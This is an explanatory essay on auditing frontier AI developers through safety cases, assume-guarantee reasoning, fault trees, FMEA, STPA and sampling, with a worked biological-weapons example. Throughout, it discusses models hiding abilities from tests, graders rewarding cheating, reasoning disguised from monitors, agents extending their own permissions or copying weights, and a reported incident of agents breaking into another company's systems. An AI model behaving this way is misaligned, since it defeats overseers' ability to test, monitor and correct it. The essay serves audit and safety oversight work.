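A safety case for a large system can contain hundreds of goals, so GSN has a modular form. Each module contains one part of the argument and usually has its own author. When a module relies on a goal that another module supports, the diagram shows that goal as an "away goal" with the other module's name. A contract between the two modules records which goal meets which need and confirms that their contexts and assumptions are compatible.

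In an audit, the modules can match the developer's components, and the contracts can match the interfaces between those components. The lead auditor can then assign each module to a specialist team and check the contracts personally. If the safeguards team replaces a filter, and the goal that the filter supports still holds under the same assumptions, the other modules can stay as they are.

Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because early training decisions affect everything that follows and a safety case should evaluate the system as a whole. However, Feakins and colleagues also note that long safety cases analyse both components and the whole system. The objection applies most strongly to modules without contracts, but a contract covers only the dependencies that somebody noticed and wrote down.

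### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Computer scientists have a method for checking whether sound modules make a sound whole. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each component comes with a conditional promise. Component A guarantees G if its environment, meaning everything outside A that can affect it, satisfies E. Component B supplies that environment. The auditor makes three checks:

1. Whenever E holds, A delivers G.
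2. B delivers its own guarantee, E′.
3. E′ is at least as strong as E, so that whenever E′ holds, E holds too (E′ ⇒ E).

If all three succeed, A and B together deliver G.

Suppose A is the developer's deployment safeguards, and G is the claim that the public service blocks or detects requests for serious help with biological weapons. The safeguards team designed its filters around a list from the capability testers, so it assumes E, that the list covers every kind of serious help the model can give. One auditor attacks the filters with requests of the listed kinds, and the filters block or detect them. Another reviews the capability test transcripts and finds the work careful. But the testers used only English text, while the public product accepts images and dozens of languages. The testers therefore established only a weaker claim about English text, E′, and G doesn't follow. Neither auditor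 made a mistake, and the lead auditor would find the problem only by comparing E with E′.

Circular assumptions can also break the inference. Suppose A guarantees G if E holds, and B guarantees E if G holds. Both guarantees can be true while E and G are both false. In AI development, testers may trust their results because they assume that training did not teach the model to hide its abilities. The training team may then cite those results as evidence for that same assumption. Even if the model does hide its abilities, each team's evidence still appears to support the other's.

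One remedy for this circularity is to support one of the claims with evidence that does not depend on the others. For example, an auditor could read the scoring rules and a sample of highly scored attempts to check whether training rewarded concealment.

The other remedy uses the order of events. Suppose a developer has each model grade the training of its successor, and staff check the first grader without relying on another model. If the first grader is sound and a sound grader always produces a sound successor, then every later grader is sound by induction. This argument is valid, but it needs both the independent check of the first grader and a guarantee that every step preserves soundness. Engineers can sometimes prove this for conventional software, but auditors of a trained model usually have only samples of its behaviour, which support a weaker guarantee.

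### A biological-weapons claim across eight components

Suppose the hypothetical developer with eight components claims that its model does not give serious help with biological weapons. The lead auditor first defines the terms. "Serious help" means help above the danger threshold in the developer's framework. "The model" includes the public product, the internal version and any copy of the weights.

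Suppose also that the tests show the model can exceed the threshold without safeguards. The claim then depends on preventing people from getting that help through the public service, internal use or stolen weights. The table shows what each component must contribute and what its team accepts from another component without checking.

| Component | Subclaim it must support | What it takes on trust |
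|---|---|---|
| Training data | Staff removed the biological material that the developer says it excludes | Internal agents that sorted documents followed the filtering rules |
| Pre-training run | The checkpoint came from the approved data, and no unrecorded run produced a second model | The training-data team delivered the filtered version |
| Reinforcement-learning environments and graders | Scoring did not reward the model for hiding abilities or evading restrictions | Capability tests would reveal such behaviour |
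| Safety post-training | The model refuses requests for serious help, including disguised ones | Graders correctly recognised refusals during training |
| Capability tests | Testers identified every kind of serious help the model can give | Reinforcement learning did not teach the model to hide abilities |
| Deployment safeguards | The public service blocks or detects requests that the model fails to refuse | The testers' list is complete |
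| Internal agents | Nobody can obtain such help unnoticed through the less restricted internal version | Weight security keeps unauthorised people and agents away from the model |
| Weight security | No outsider, employee or agent can copy the weights undetected | Internal agents cannot extend their own permissions |

In the table, graders and capability tests depend on each other, and so do internal agents and weight security. The auditor can break the first circular dependency by examining scored attempts directly, and the second by testing whether an agent with ordinary permissions can gain additional ones.

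The subclaims also differ in how much the main claim depends on them. All three routes must be closed, but on the public route, refusals and filters can each compensate if the other fails. The training-data subclaim adds little here, because the tests have already shown that the model is capable despite the data filtering. If the developer instead argued that the model lacked the ability altogether, that subclaim would matter more, and the auditor would concentrate on the capability tests and the training that could distort them. A failed filter or stolen weights would then matter much less for this risk.

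Dividing the audit by claim lets an auditor quickly decide which records to ignore, but a component that supports none of the chosen claims gets no scrutiny. The lead auditor should therefore compare the finished tree of claims with a full list of components. Even if each subclaim is probably true, the main claim may not be, because the chances of error add up across the tree.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

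*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) was an early statement of the idea that a developer should be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It counted design, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development. According to Feakins and colleagues, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety frameworks. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have also published sample arguments, including one that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities and another that relies on measures to control a model's behaviour.

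Most of this work focuses on the decision to deploy, which Feakins and colleagues consider its main weakness. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not merely because test flights did not crash. They want frontier developers to document comparable decisions, such as changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or weighing the risks of a design whose reasoning would be harder to read. They also argue that a more capable model needs a safer organisation around it, and reject the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems.

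This criticism matters for how auditors divide the work. An auditor has little reason to examine training data or graders if the safety case rests only on tests before release, whereas a case that covers the system's whole life requires evidence about each component.

Apollo Research has divided a different risk by claim, namely that a model tries to subvert its developers' control over it or its successors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo lists four things that a developer must be able to claim:

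1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that it has no tendency towards subversion.
3. It never attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Its developers would detect reasoning that led to subversion.

In the eight-component example, an auditor checking the first claim would examine the environments and graders. For the second, the testers would examine what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. For the third, an auditor would examine the internal agents. The fourth concerns monitoring, which spans several components.

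In November 2026 Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI examining these four areas (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Within weeks, the two were arguing over access. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had taken the audit's whole scope to be part of one model's training (Infobae, *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría*, 2026). OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, that it included the company's largest training run so far, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused. Nightingale, an AI safety non-profit, predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

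Scope matters so much because of how the claims are worded. One transcript showing attempted subversion could disprove the claim that a model never attempted it during internal use, but confirming the claim would require evidence about all internal use. An auditor with access to a single training run could learn a good deal about that run's incentives but almost nothing about what staff and agents did elsewhere.

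### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because complications at new levels of capability make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment.

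The technical part of the case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring, which the Chinese financial journalist 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes in detail in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. For alignment training, staff and AI agents review the datasets, fix any environments where a model can score well by cheating, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. Containment keeps the model inside its training environment. Monitoring checks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

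These three parts support one another. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies more on containment and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains wider access. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems, that containment alone was not enough.

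But the three parts also make assumptions about each other. Monitors work better when a model's written reasoning shows what it intends to do. If graders score that reasoning, training may teach the model to disguise it, so the guidelines say automated graders should not see the reasoning. In assume-guarantee terms, the monitoring team assumes E, that training did not distort the reasoning, and the training team has to guarantee it. An auditor can check this guarantee in the grader's settings.

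Another guideline covers assumptions that carry over from one model to the next. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, for example as data or as grades for another model. If a developer later finds that a grader was misaligned, it would then know which other safety cases had relied on that grader's scores.

The operational part includes several checks on the safety case. Someone else on the team looks for flaws in the case, assesses the risk independently and writes a "dissent report", and the training team has to respond. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument, and the developer has a plan to pause affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the case. In November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety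 cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage.

### Bias, authorship and missing branches

The most familiar objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. A writer whose task is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for support and explain away doubts. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork.

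The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case requires gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and they call the alternative "paper safety". Their reply is a fair account of good practice, but the Nimrod case came from an industry that already knew what good practice was. An auditor can counter the bias by looking for the best support for the opposite claim, that the model does give serious help. This produces a list of defeaters that the developer has to answer in its safety case.

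A related objection is that the audited company writes the argument. It can choose a convenient claim, define "serious help" generously and pick the tests. It makes sense for the company to write the first draft, since its staff know the system best and companies also write the financial statements that accountants audit. But the auditor should not be confined to that draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has agreed to give safety-case documents to Transluce, one of its outside assessors.

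OpenAI's dissent report helps only if employees feel free to disagree. In October 2026 the company dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as before. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, an auditor should interview the writers of dissent reports privately and look for cases where a dissent changed or stopped a run.

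Missing subclaims are harder to deal with. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's guidelines but worried about listing risks one by one, and doubted that following all the guidelines would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Checking each branch carefully cannot reveal a risk that nobody put in the tree. Comparing the tree with the full list of components catches some omissions, as does asking which branch would have warned of each past incident, such as the Hugging Face attack.

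Auditors should also spend some of their time on searches that do not start from a claim. The evaluation organisation METR has an agreement with OpenAI to do this. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but the first phase covers only that run.

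## Ranking the parts by risk

A tree of claims shows which parts a conclusion depends on, but the auditor still has to decide how much time to spend on each part. Financial auditors start with the errors that would matter most in the accounts as a whole and work down from there. Safety engineers study how failures of single parts combine into an accident. Auditors of AI developers can borrow from both, although they lack most of the failure data that engineers use.

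### Working down from the whole

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* covers the audit of a company's internal controls, the checks that keep its accounts accurate. The auditor looks for material weaknesses, which leave a reasonable possibility that a serious misstatement will get past the controls. The reasoning runs from the top down:

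1. Form a view of the overall risks, starting from the financial statements as a whole.
2. Examine the controls that affect the entire company, such as the board's oversight and the barriers to managers overriding the rules.
3. Identify the accounts in which a serious misstatement is reasonably possible, and the assertions at risk, such as that the recorded sales took place.
4. Ask what could go wrong with each assertion, often by following one transaction from its origin to the final records (a "walkthrough").
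5. Select for testing the controls that address those risks.

This order saves work because the auditor can skip a control if its failure could not lead to a serious misstatement. The auditor can also skip a control that duplicates another, unless the company needs the duplication itself as a protection.

For the controls that remain, auditors need more evidence as the risk increases. Asking staff gives the weakest evidence and is never enough alone. Watching them work is better, inspecting documents is better still, and performing the control again is usually best. The PCAOB lists several reasons to demand more evidence, including recent changes, a history of errors, new staff, and controls that involve difficult judgments or rely on other controls. Most of these apply to frontier developers. For example, Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases occur roughly every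 110 days.

For the hypothetical developer with eight components, the auditor would start from the main claim, that the model does not give serious help with biological weapons. The auditor would then consider company-wide controls, such as who can stop a release, and after that how harm could occur through the public service, internal use or stolen weights. The auditor would choose components only after these steps. In a walkthrough, the auditor might follow one document written by an internal agent through the filters, into the training dataset and on to a checkpoint, asking staff at each step what they check and what they do when they find an error.

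The exception for duplicate controls applies here. The developer relies on refusals and filters to back each other up, so the auditor should test both.

### Materiality

Auditors need a way to separate serious problems from trivial ones. Under US securities law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably see it as significantly changing the total mix of information. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to translate this standard into a specific amount for the accounts as a whole. An auditor might choose $5 million for a company that earns $100 million a year. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, because small errors can add up, and may set an even lower one for sensitive matters such as deals that involve a conflict of interest.

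AI auditors have no common unit for adding up the severity of different flaws, such as a leaky filter and a missing log. They could use a threshold of harm, such as the one in the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk. That would keep trivial findings out of the conclusion, but a threshold is hard to apply to a single component, since a flaw like a missing log does not cause deaths by itself.

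Under a definition closer to the investor's, a finding would be material if it could change a reasonable reader's view on whether to train, use or release the model. By that test, a model that answers 2 per cent of disguised weapons requests has a material problem if the filters fail on the same requests, but may not if the filters stop those answers.

Two rules for judging weaknesses in financial controls also apply well to AI audits. First, severity depends on what could happen rather than what has happened, so an unprotected copy of the weights is a severe problem even if nobody has taken it. Second, several small weaknesses that affect the same account, or in an AI audit the same claim, can together be material. The lead auditor should define materiality in writing before the work starts, with stricter limits for individual teams if several share the audit.

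### The audit risk model

Financial auditors often connect risk to the amount of testing with a short formula:

AR = IR × CR × DR

- Audit risk (AR) is the risk that a material problem exists and the auditor gives a favourable conclusion anyway.
- Inherent risk (IR) is the chance that a material problem arises, before considering any controls.
- Control risk (CR) is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or detect the problem.
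- Detection risk (DR) is the chance that the auditor's own work misses a problem that got past the controls.

The PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the four risks but describes audit risk only as a "function" of the others. An appendix to *AS 2315* expresses audit risk as the product of the others and splits detection risk into two factors, one for comparisons that would reveal odd figures and one for tests of individual items.

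The auditor can assess inherent risk (IR) and control risk (CR) but can't change them, because they depend on the company. The auditor therefore chooses a target for audit risk (AR) and solves for detection risk (DR): DR = AR/(IR × CR). If the target is 5 per cent, and the auditor puts a component's inherent risk at 0.8 and its control risk at 0.5, detection risk can be at most 0.05/(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. The auditor's tests must then be thorough enough to miss no more than one problem in eight.

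If the auditor raises no false alarms, a favourable conclusion in this example has about a 7.7 per cent chance of being wrong, higher than the 5 per cent a reader might assume. There is a 60 per cent chance that no problem got past the controls and a 5 per cent chance that one did and the auditor missed it. The conclusion is therefore favourable 65 per cent of the time, and wrong in 5/65 of those cases.

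If the auditor puts inherent risk at 0.2 and control risk at 0.25, the allowed detection risk is 0.05/(0.2 × 0.25) = 1. The auditor could miss every problem and still meet the target, so the formula requires no testing.

That answer is dangerous when the inputs are guesses. If both risks are actually 0.5, an auditor who does no testing accepts an audit risk of 25 per cent, five times the target. The audit would not reveal the mistake, because the auditor skipped the tests that could have corrected the low guesses. A developer could therefore talk an auditor out of checking its controls by describing them persuasively.

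Financial auditing has rules against this. The appendix includes a warning that the model is not meant as a complete mathematical formula, although its table marks combinations for which a test of individual items "may not be necessary". The PCAOB's stricter *AS 2301* requires the auditor to set control risk at its maximum unless there is enough evidence that the controls work. In the second example, control risk would then be 1 and detection risk 0.25, so the auditor would have to catch at least three in four problems. The auditor must also test the figures themselves for every significant account, however good the controls seem.

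An AI auditor could adopt both rules. When checking capability tests, for example, the auditor would read some transcripts and re-run some tests even if the developer's review procedure looked excellent.

The multiplication also gives the wrong result if the auditor treats related failures as independent. Control risk must mean the chance that controls fail when the problem is present. For example, if reinforcement learning has taught a model to hide its abilities, the developer's tests will miss them, and an auditor who repeats those tests a hundred times will probably miss them too. The auditor would need a different kind of evidence, such as the scoring rules. The PCAOB likewise says of accounts that more testing cannot address a risk unless the evidence is relevant and reliable.

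### Fault trees and importance measures

The audit risk model assesses one component or claim at a time. Engineers compare components using a fault tree, a diagram of how single failures ("basic events") combine to cause an accident (the "top event"). An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen to cause the event above it, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough.

A small tree for the biological-weapons example has three basic events. Harm follows if someone steals the weights, or if testers miss a dangerous capability and the safeguards also fail. Suppose the events are independent, with probabilities of 0.01 for the theft and 0.1 for each of the other two. The second route has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the same as the first. The probability of harm by either route is 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199.

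The engineering software company PTC defines a cut set in *Fussell-Vesely Importance* as a set of basic events that together cause the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any event would stop it from being a cut set. This tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains only the theft, and the other contains the missed capability and the failed safeguards.

Engineers have several measures of a basic event's importance. Haugen and Rausand's *Importance of Basic Events* defines one that the mathematician Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Birnbaum importance is the probability of the top event if the basic event happens, minus its probability if the basic event does not happen. For the theft, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.01, so the importance is 0.99. For the missed capability, they are 0.109 and 0.01, so the importance is 0.099.

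An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability that at least one minimal cut set containing it has occurred, given that the accident (the top event) has occurred. For both the theft and the missed capability, this is 0.01/0.0199, or about 0.50.

| Basic event | Probability | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the weights | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
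| Testers miss a dangerous capability | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.50 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.50 |

The measures give different rankings because Birnbaum importance is how much the risk of harm depends on whether an event happens, while Fussell-Vesely importance is the probability, given that harm has occurred, that a route involving the event was open. Theft is a tenth as likely as a missed capability, but it can cause harm without a second failure, so the two contribute equally to the risk.

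Birnbaum importance shows an auditor where a wrong estimate would matter most. If the true probability of theft were 0.06 instead of 0.01, the probability of harm would rise from about 0.02 to 0.07. Adding the same 0.05 to the probability of a missed capability would raise the probability of harm only to about 0.025. Haugen and Rausand suggest starting with rough estimates and then spending most of the time getting better data on the events with high Birnbaum importance.

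They also note that Birnbaum importance ignores how likely the event itself is, which may be a weakness. An event that would surely cause harm but almost never happens still scores close to 1. Multiplying the score by the event's probability corrects for this and gives how much the risk would fall if the event could never happen. In the example, that is 0.0099 for both theft and the missed capability. A developer would gain equally from eliminating either one, but an auditor deciding which estimate to check should start with theft.

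These results assume that the failures are independent. The filters are based on the testers' list, so they may well fail to stop anything missing from it. If a missed capability always led to failed safeguards, the probability of harm would rise to 1 − (0.99 × 0.9) = 0.109, more than five times the original figure. The Birnbaum importance of a missed capability would rise to 0.99, equal to the original figure for theft. An auditor should therefore ask how the safeguards team uses the testers' results before trusting any ranking from the tree.

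### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which dates from US military procedures of the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system, whereas a fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. For each part, a team lists the ways it could fail, the effects of each failure, its likely causes, and the controls that should prevent or detect it. The method suits a part-by-part audit because each part gets its own list of possible failures, including ones that nobody has yet connected to a particular accident.

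In the traditional version, the team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a "risk priority number". The scores below are invented for the example developer.

| Component | Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environments and graders | A grader gives high scores for cheating | The model learns to cheat on other tasks | 7 | 6 | 7 | 294 |
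| Deployment safeguards | Filters block ordinary biology homework | Students lose a useful service | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Weight security | An employee copies the weights | Outsiders can run the model without filters | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |

The product ranks the blocked homework above the stolen weights because the scores are ordinal. They show which of two failures is worse, but not by how much, so a severity of 10 need not be two and a half times as bad as a severity of 4. If the team relabeled the top severity level as 20, the levels would stay in the same order, but the theft's product would become 120 and exceed the homework's. A ranking that depends on the choice of labels is a poor basis for allocating an auditor's time.

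The car industry has moved away from multiplying the scores for similar reasons. In 2019 its American and German trade bodies published a joint handbook that replaces the multiplication with a table that gives severity the most weight. An AI auditor could likewise rank failures by severity first, then rank those of similar severity by frequency and difficulty of detection.

Averages of ordinal scores need the same caution. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi et al., 2024) compares auditing in nine regulated settings, such as aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. It averages several factors, including possible harm to outsiders and the cost of verifying a company's claims, but shows only the ranks and states that the distances between them are not meaningful. An auditor who ranks components by such scores should do the same, and not report that one component is "twice as risky" as another.

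Even with better scoring, FMEA can also overlook accidents in which every part does what its designers intended, because the team usually considers one failure at a time.

### Systems-theoretic process analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such accidents. The method treats safety as a problem of control: people and machines give instructions, receive feedback, and may act on a wrong picture of what they control. Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

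1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. For each control action, ask whether it could be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance through missing feedback or a mistaken belief.

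The example developer's internal agents have just gained permission to start training runs. One loss to prevent is the theft of weights, and one hazard is an agent that can copy weights without anyone noticing. The head of research engineering controls the agents' permissions, and the security team can suspend their accounts. Suppose research engineering grants the new permission on Monday, but the logs from training runs do not reach the security team until Thursday. Granting the permission that early is the unsafe action, because for three days nobody is watching what the agents do with their new access, even though the permission system and the logging system both work as designed.

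Suppose instead that the security team suspends a suspicious agent. This closes the agent's account, but a training run the agent started continues under a different one. The team's screen shows the agent as suspended, so the team believes it has stopped the activity. An auditor who tested only whether suspension closes accounts would record a pass.

Researchers have applied the method to AI, though mostly on paper. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani et al., 2023) used both FMEA and STPA on the development of a text-to-image product, covering data processing, the product's links to other models, and its use. It found social and ethical hazards as well as technical failures. Many of these came from interactions between models, users and development teams.

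Simon Mylius (2025) came closer to a frontier audit in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He started from a published safety-case sketch for a hypothetical AI agent used inside a developer, in which monitoring and other controls are expected to stop the agent from leaking sensitive information. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and traced how some of them could arise. He concluded that the method can find causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and suggested using it to check existing tests and capability thresholds. Because the deployment was hypothetical, he could not measure how often those causes occur or test whether an auditor would find them in practice.

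STPA does not assign probabilities, so it cannot rank its results, and the auditor still has to choose from what is often a long list. The method is most useful before the ranking, because a fault tree can only rank the failures that someone has put into it. In the example, the three-day gap in logging would become a new basic event on the theft route.

### The value of information

A component that matters a great deal to safety can be a poor choice for an audit if no finding would change what anyone does. Decision theorists measure how useful a finding would be by its value of information, which is the expected loss from the best choice available now minus the expected loss if the decision-maker can see the result before choosing.

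Suppose a developer's board must decide whether to release a model now or delay it. A delay causes a loss of 5 units. A release causes no loss if the safeguards are adequate and a loss of 100 units if they are not. The board puts the chance that they are inadequate at 4 per cent. Releasing has an expected loss of 0.04 × 100 = 4 units, which is less than 5, so the board would release the model.

With a perfect examination of the safeguards, the board would delay in the 4 per cent of cases where the safeguards are inadequate and release in the rest. The expected loss would be 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, so the examination is worth 4 − 0.2 = 3.8 units. If the auditor found only half of the inadequate safeguards and raised no false alarms, the expected loss would be (0.02 × 5) + (0.02 × 100) = 2.1. The examination would then be worth 4 − 2.1 = 1.9 units, and the board should not pay more than that for it.

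By contrast, examining the training-data filters has no value for this release, because the board will base its decision on the strength of the safeguards whatever the auditor finds about the filters. It could be very useful before the developer trains its next model.

Information is worth most when the decision is close and the evidence is thin. If the board had good reason to put the chance of inadequate safeguards at 0.01 per cent, even a perfect examination would be worth less than 0.01 units. But an auditor should be wary of basing that calculation on the company's own confidence, for the same reason as in the audit risk model.

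The answer also depends on whose losses count. Much of the harm from a misused model would fall on outsiders. If the board counted only the 20 units that the company would lose, the perfect examination would seem to be worth 0.6 units instead of 3.8. An auditor who works for the public's benefit should use the larger figure, even if the company pays for the audit.

Auditors can also use early results to decide what to examine next. After two days of reviewing access logs, they may be able to tell whether a two-month simulated break-in is worth the cost. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. A contract that fixes every test in advance would prevent this.

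The calculation leaves out deterrence. If staff know that auditors never look at a low-ranked component, they have less reason to keep it in order. Financial auditors therefore do some work that a risk ranking alone would not justify. The PCAOB suggests that they test accounts they would otherwise not test, change the timing from year to year, and arrive unannounced. AI auditors could set aside part of their time for similar checks and choose some of them at random.

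### No failure statistics

Engineers who analyse a nuclear plant can look up how often a type of valve fails. Nobody has comparable figures for graders or for a laboratory's release decisions, and figures from last year's models might not apply to this year's. Stein and colleagues say the harm that advanced AI could cause to outsiders is also difficult to estimate reliably. Because these inputs are guesses, a risk figure with three decimal places can look more reliable than it is.

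The auditor can reduce this problem by replacing each guess with a range and checking whether the order changes. In the fault tree above, suppose the probabilities of a missed capability and of failed safeguards each lie between 0.01 and 0.5, and the probability of theft lies between 0.001 and 0.05. The Birnbaum importance of theft is then at least 0.75, while that of a missed capability is at most about 0.5. Theft ranks first across these ranges, so the auditor can act on that ranking without exact figures.

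The Fussell-Vesely ranking is much less stable. Across the ranges, theft contributes anywhere from 1/250 as much as a missed capability to 500 times as much. An auditor who needed that ranking would have to find better evidence first or say that the order is unknown.

Financial auditors can judge that a failure is reasonably possible without giving it a probability, and AI auditors can often do the same. Near misses and past incidents also help auditors judge risk, even when there are too few to estimate a failure rate.

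### Rare and severe outcomes

Expected loss can hide the worst cases. A failure with a 10 per cent chance of causing $10 million in damage has the same expected loss, $1 million, as one with a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10 billion. But the second probability is much harder to estimate, and if the estimate is ten times too low, the true expected loss is $10 million. For some disasters, nobody can put a sensible upper limit on the damage.

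One answer is to require the auditor, at a minimum, to directly test every component whose failure could by itself cause catastrophic harm, however unlikely that failure seems. In the fault tree, this means testing weight security. Financial auditors must similarly carry out tests designed specifically for what they call significant risks, which include every risk of fraud. The minimum for AI audits could grow to cover everything, since an imaginative analyst can connect almost any component to a catastrophe. The lead auditor can limit it by requiring a written explanation of how the failure would lead to the harm.

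### Rankings supplied by the company

An auditor has to ask the developer's staff where the risks are, but the staff may have reasons to draw attention away from them. A manager may play down a weak component to protect a release date, or overlook a risk that the company has never considered.

Financial auditors face the same difficulty. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2110*, they ask the audit committee and others in the company about the risks, as well as management. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission warns that auditors can be biased toward looking for error and overlook fraud. An AI auditor with the same bias would look for careless testing but not for test results that had been deliberately removed.

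An auditor can draft a ranking before seeing the company's, then investigate the largest differences. Junior staff and people who have recently changed teams may know of problems that their managers leave out. The auditor can also use evidence that the company did not prepare for the audit, such as incident records and logs of computing use. When the auditor relies on the company's own tests, it makes sense to follow the PCAOB's rule that the auditor should personally do more of the work as the risk increases. The auditor should not rely on testers who are not objective, however expert they are.

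If the auditor kept some of the ranking confidential, the developer would find it harder to prepare only the parts that the auditor plans to examine. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. The developer still needs to know enough to arrange access, so the auditor could disclose which components are in scope but not which records or tests will get the most attention.

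### The pull towards easy work

Auditors tend to examine the parts that are cheapest to audit. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest and the least disruptive to a developer's releases. They rate model audits as the most disruptive, because examining a model can delay its release. An auditor with a fixed fee and an impatient client could easily spend most of the time on policies and committee minutes and still describe the audit as risk-based.

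Laws can push auditors the same way. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk. It cites New York City's 2021 law on auditing AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

Cost is a legitimate reason to leave something out, and the value of information takes it into account. But if cost affects the risk ranking unnoticed, a component can seem unimportant because it is hard to inspect. The auditor can guard against this by ranking the components by risk first, then estimating the cost of examining them in a separate column. If the graders rank highest but the audit covers only the written policy about them, readers can then see that the highest-ranked component went untested, and why.

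## Sampling within parts too large to examine whole

Some components are too large to examine whole, even if they rank high. A training dataset may contain a billion documents, and a reinforcement-learning run may produce millions of scored attempts. The auditor has to examine some of the items and infer something about the rest, which the PCAOB calls audit sampling.

### How many checks are needed

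Suppose a fraction *f* of the items in a component are faulty, and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each pick misses the faults with probability 1 − *f*. If the picks are independent, they all miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one fault is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Solving for *n* gives the number of checks needed to reach a chosen probability P:

*n* ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − *f*)

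For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, the auditor needs 59 checks if 5 per cent of items are faulty, and 299 if 1 per cent are. The number of checks needed is about 3/*f*, where *f* is the fraction of items that are faulty. The size of the component hardly matters unless the component is small, so at a 5 per cent fault rate, 59 checks are enough for ten thousand transcripts or ten million. A small component needs fewer checks, such as 45 if 5 items in 100 are faulty.

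The formula assumes that each pick is independent of the others. That is nearly true when the auditor draws single items from a long list, but not when they draw items in batches. Suppose a grader broke for one day in a hundred and mis-scored every attempt that day. An auditor who reads 59 attempts drawn from the whole period has a 45 per cent chance of seeing the problem, compared with 1 per cent for an auditor who picks one day at random and reads 59 attempts from it.

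A part can contain faults even if a sample from it finds none. If 59 checks find nothing, the auditor can say that a fault rate of 5 per cent or more would have produced that result at most 5 per cent of the time. But a fault rate of 1 per cent would produce it more than half the time.

The auditor must also recognise a fault on seeing it. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard calls the danger of failing to do so "nonsampling risk" and warns that it remains even if the auditor examines every item. If the auditor recognises a fault with probability *d*, *fd* replaces *f* in the formula. At a fault rate of 5 per cent, an auditor who recognises half the faults needs 119 checks instead of 59.

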